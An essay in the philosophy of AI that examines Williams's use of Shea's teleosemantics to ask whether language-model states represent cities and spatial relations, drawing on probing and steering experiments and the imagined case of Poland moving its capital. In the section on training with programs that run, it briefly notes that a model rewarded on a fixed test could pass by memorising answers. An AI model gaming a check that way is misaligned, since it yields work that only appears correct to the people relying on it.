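Williams argues that a correspondence between a model's states and the world may be a by-product. If writers use colour terms in a pattern that mirrors the colours, a model that exploits this pattern will also mirror the colours, whether or not mirroring them contributes to its success. Williams therefore uses Shea's two requirements for exploitation to test whether the model is causally sensitive to the relations among its states and whether their match with the world is relevant to its success.

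Several experiments bear on causal sensitivity. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7B whose value affected which decade the model predicted for a song, film or book. This doesn't show that relations between the model's states affect its predictions. Williams thinks the capital-city experiments come closer to showing that, and speculates that a model might measure the step from "France" to "Paris" and then take the same step from "Poland". Merullo and colleagues didn't show that the model measures any step, but it may not have to. Adding the same vector can work for both Poland and China only if the states for countries and capitals are suitably arranged, so the result depends on relations among the states either way.

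More recent work studies positions and relations described in a prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pushing activations along three spatial directions changed a model's answers about where an object was. This result is suggestive, but the experiments on carrying in addition showed that researchers can sometimes control an answer through directions the model doesn't need. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also found that changing activations shifted spatial answers, but it describes the spatial information as fragmented and only weakly connected to the models' decisions. Linear probes recovered that information with an R² of 0.40 at best.

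Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relationships, even between things with made-up names. Associations learned in training can't easily explain this, since made-up names have hardly any. The models mostly stored links between pairs of items and combined them when answering, rather than giving each item a position in one coordinate system. By altering the stored links, Qin and colleagues implanted "false memories" that changed the models' behaviour predictably.

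This seems to be the best evidence so far that processing in language models is sensitive to relational structure, but the structure is different from the one Gurnee and Tegmark looked for. A system can work out from "A is north of B" and "B is north of C" that A is north of C without assigning a latitude to any of them. The evidence also doesn't settle whether the test of success relevance is met, because a model can reason correctly about a described arrangement that does not exist.

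### If Poland moved its capital

Williams illustrates success relevance by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and nobody has retrained the model. The model still outputs "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. It has failed if its task is to give true answers, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write next, because most people would still write "Warsaw". We therefore need to know what counts as success before we can tell which match explains it.

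Williams looks to the model's training, since on Shea's account a system's task depends on which outcomes past feedback has reinforced. In pre-training, the feedback is the difference between the model's prediction and the next word in a document. If the document contains a falsehood, training pushes the model towards predicting it. Many developers then train the model further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the further training. If people prefer some answers because they are true, truth has helped to shape the model. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, while one also trained on human feedback can acquire the task of giving true answers.

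The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because people reward what they believe to be true. The table shows how "Warsaw" would measure up against four standards.

| Standard | Before the news spreads | After everyone writes "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | Fails | Fails |
| It predicts what people write | Succeeds | Fails |
| A rater who relies on common knowledge approves | Succeeds | Fails |
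| A rater who checks the facts approves | Fails | Fails |

In this example, a rater who relies on common knowledge rewards exactly what pre-training rewards. Human feedback sets a different standard only when raters know or find out something that most writers get wrong. Williams could reply that feedback doesn't have to be perfect. A frog's task is to catch flies even though it sometimes swallows something else, and the model's task could likewise be to say what is true if raters' correct judgements explain why its habits persisted. That seems fair, but it makes the model's task depend on how carefully the raters worked.

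It is also unclear how far the effects of human feedback extend. A model learns most of its geography in pre-training, and the raters may never have seen a question about Poland. Feedback might still have reinforced a general habit of using stored facts to answer truly, which could give the existing map a new function. To test this, researchers could compare the same model before and after human feedback, on questions where the truth differs from what people usually write. Gurnee and Tegmark used base models, which haven't had this further training, so their results can't settle the question.

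Williams also leaves out deliberate design, which Shea accepts as a source of tasks for machines. If a company builds a quiz program on a model that has only been pre-trained, the program arguably has the task of answering truly because the company made it to do that.

A model whose task is to predict text might use facts about the world to do so. Williams imagines a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the correct capitals and then adjust its answer to fit the writer. This could be an efficient way to predict many writers who make different mistakes. So knowing that a model's success is measured by how well it predicts text isn't enough by itself to determine which match the model exploits.

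To test whether a model succeeds because its activations match real relations or because they match patterns among words, Williams proposes improving each match separately and comparing the effects on success. This requires cases where the real relations and the word patterns differ. For instance, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", although Canberra is the capital. In the closest experiment Williams discusses, Chen and others (2023) shifted the activations for a city away from those that fitted its true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. But Chen and others measured whether answers were true in models that had only been pre-trained, and they didn't adjust the match with word patterns. Another weakness, suggested by Barenholtz's results, is that naming a country requires only the coarse grouping that word associations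 already provide.

Williams's test may also be harder to carry out than the Sydney example suggests. How often two names occur together is a crude summary of a text. People who write "the capital of Australia is" usually continue with "Canberra", so a richer description of the text would agree with the facts here. Such a description would differ from the facts only where writers are commonly wrong or out of date, as they are about Kraków in Williams's story.

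### When the world does the checking

Williams mentions SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model helps to control a robot. When someone tells it about a spilled drink, it breaks the job into steps such as finding a sponge and wiping up the spill. Connecting a model to a robot doesn't change the training it has already had, so this alone wouldn't give its states a new history of success. But if engineers rewarded the system whenever the spill was gone, and adjusted the model accordingly, the feedback would depend on the sponge and the floor, regardless of what anyone has written about them.

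Suppose training rewards a model for writing programs that run correctly. Popular but mistaken code might be an excellent prediction of what programmers write, and a hurried rater might approve it, but it would fail when run. If the model's internal states tracked the values of the program's variables, the match between those states and values could directly explain the model's success.

Such training supports only content that is relevant to the outcome. Lyon's location does not affect whether a sorting program works, so training on programs gives a model's map of France no new role. The check must also depend on what the model is supposed to learn. If the test always uses the same three lists, a program that only stores three answers will pass, and the model will have learned about the test instead of about sorting.

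### Text as the go-between

A sceptic can accept that some models have the task of giving true answers and still object that cities are like the brightness in Shea's lit arena example, which mattered to the rat only because it correlated with distance. The model's states match the cities only because they match the text, and the text matches the cities. If the cities moved but the text stayed the same, training would produce the same model.

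This objection is strong for a model whose only task is to predict text. Where writers are wrong about the world, states that matched the world more closely would usually make the model's predictions worse. Unless we find that the model stores the facts and adjusts them for different writers, we have more reason to think its states stand for patterns in the text than for the world.

When the task is to answer truly, Shea's test supports the view that the model's internal states stand for the world rather than the text, because a closer match with the cities always helps, whereas matching the text helps only where the text is right. The text is then the model's source of information about the cities, much as a book is for someone who has never been to Poland.

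The sceptic can still ask what connects the model's "north" with north. Someone who learns about Poland from a book has already walked around other places, whereas the model has only text. If we turned the world upside down but kept every sentence the same, the relations among the model's states would fit the new world as well as the old one. This is Newman's problem again, and more text doesn't solve it, because the added sentences would fit both worlds too. A robot that had to drive north to succeed could supply the connection. A rater might supply it less directly, by asking the model which of two cities is further north and marking its answer against what she learned by travelling between them.
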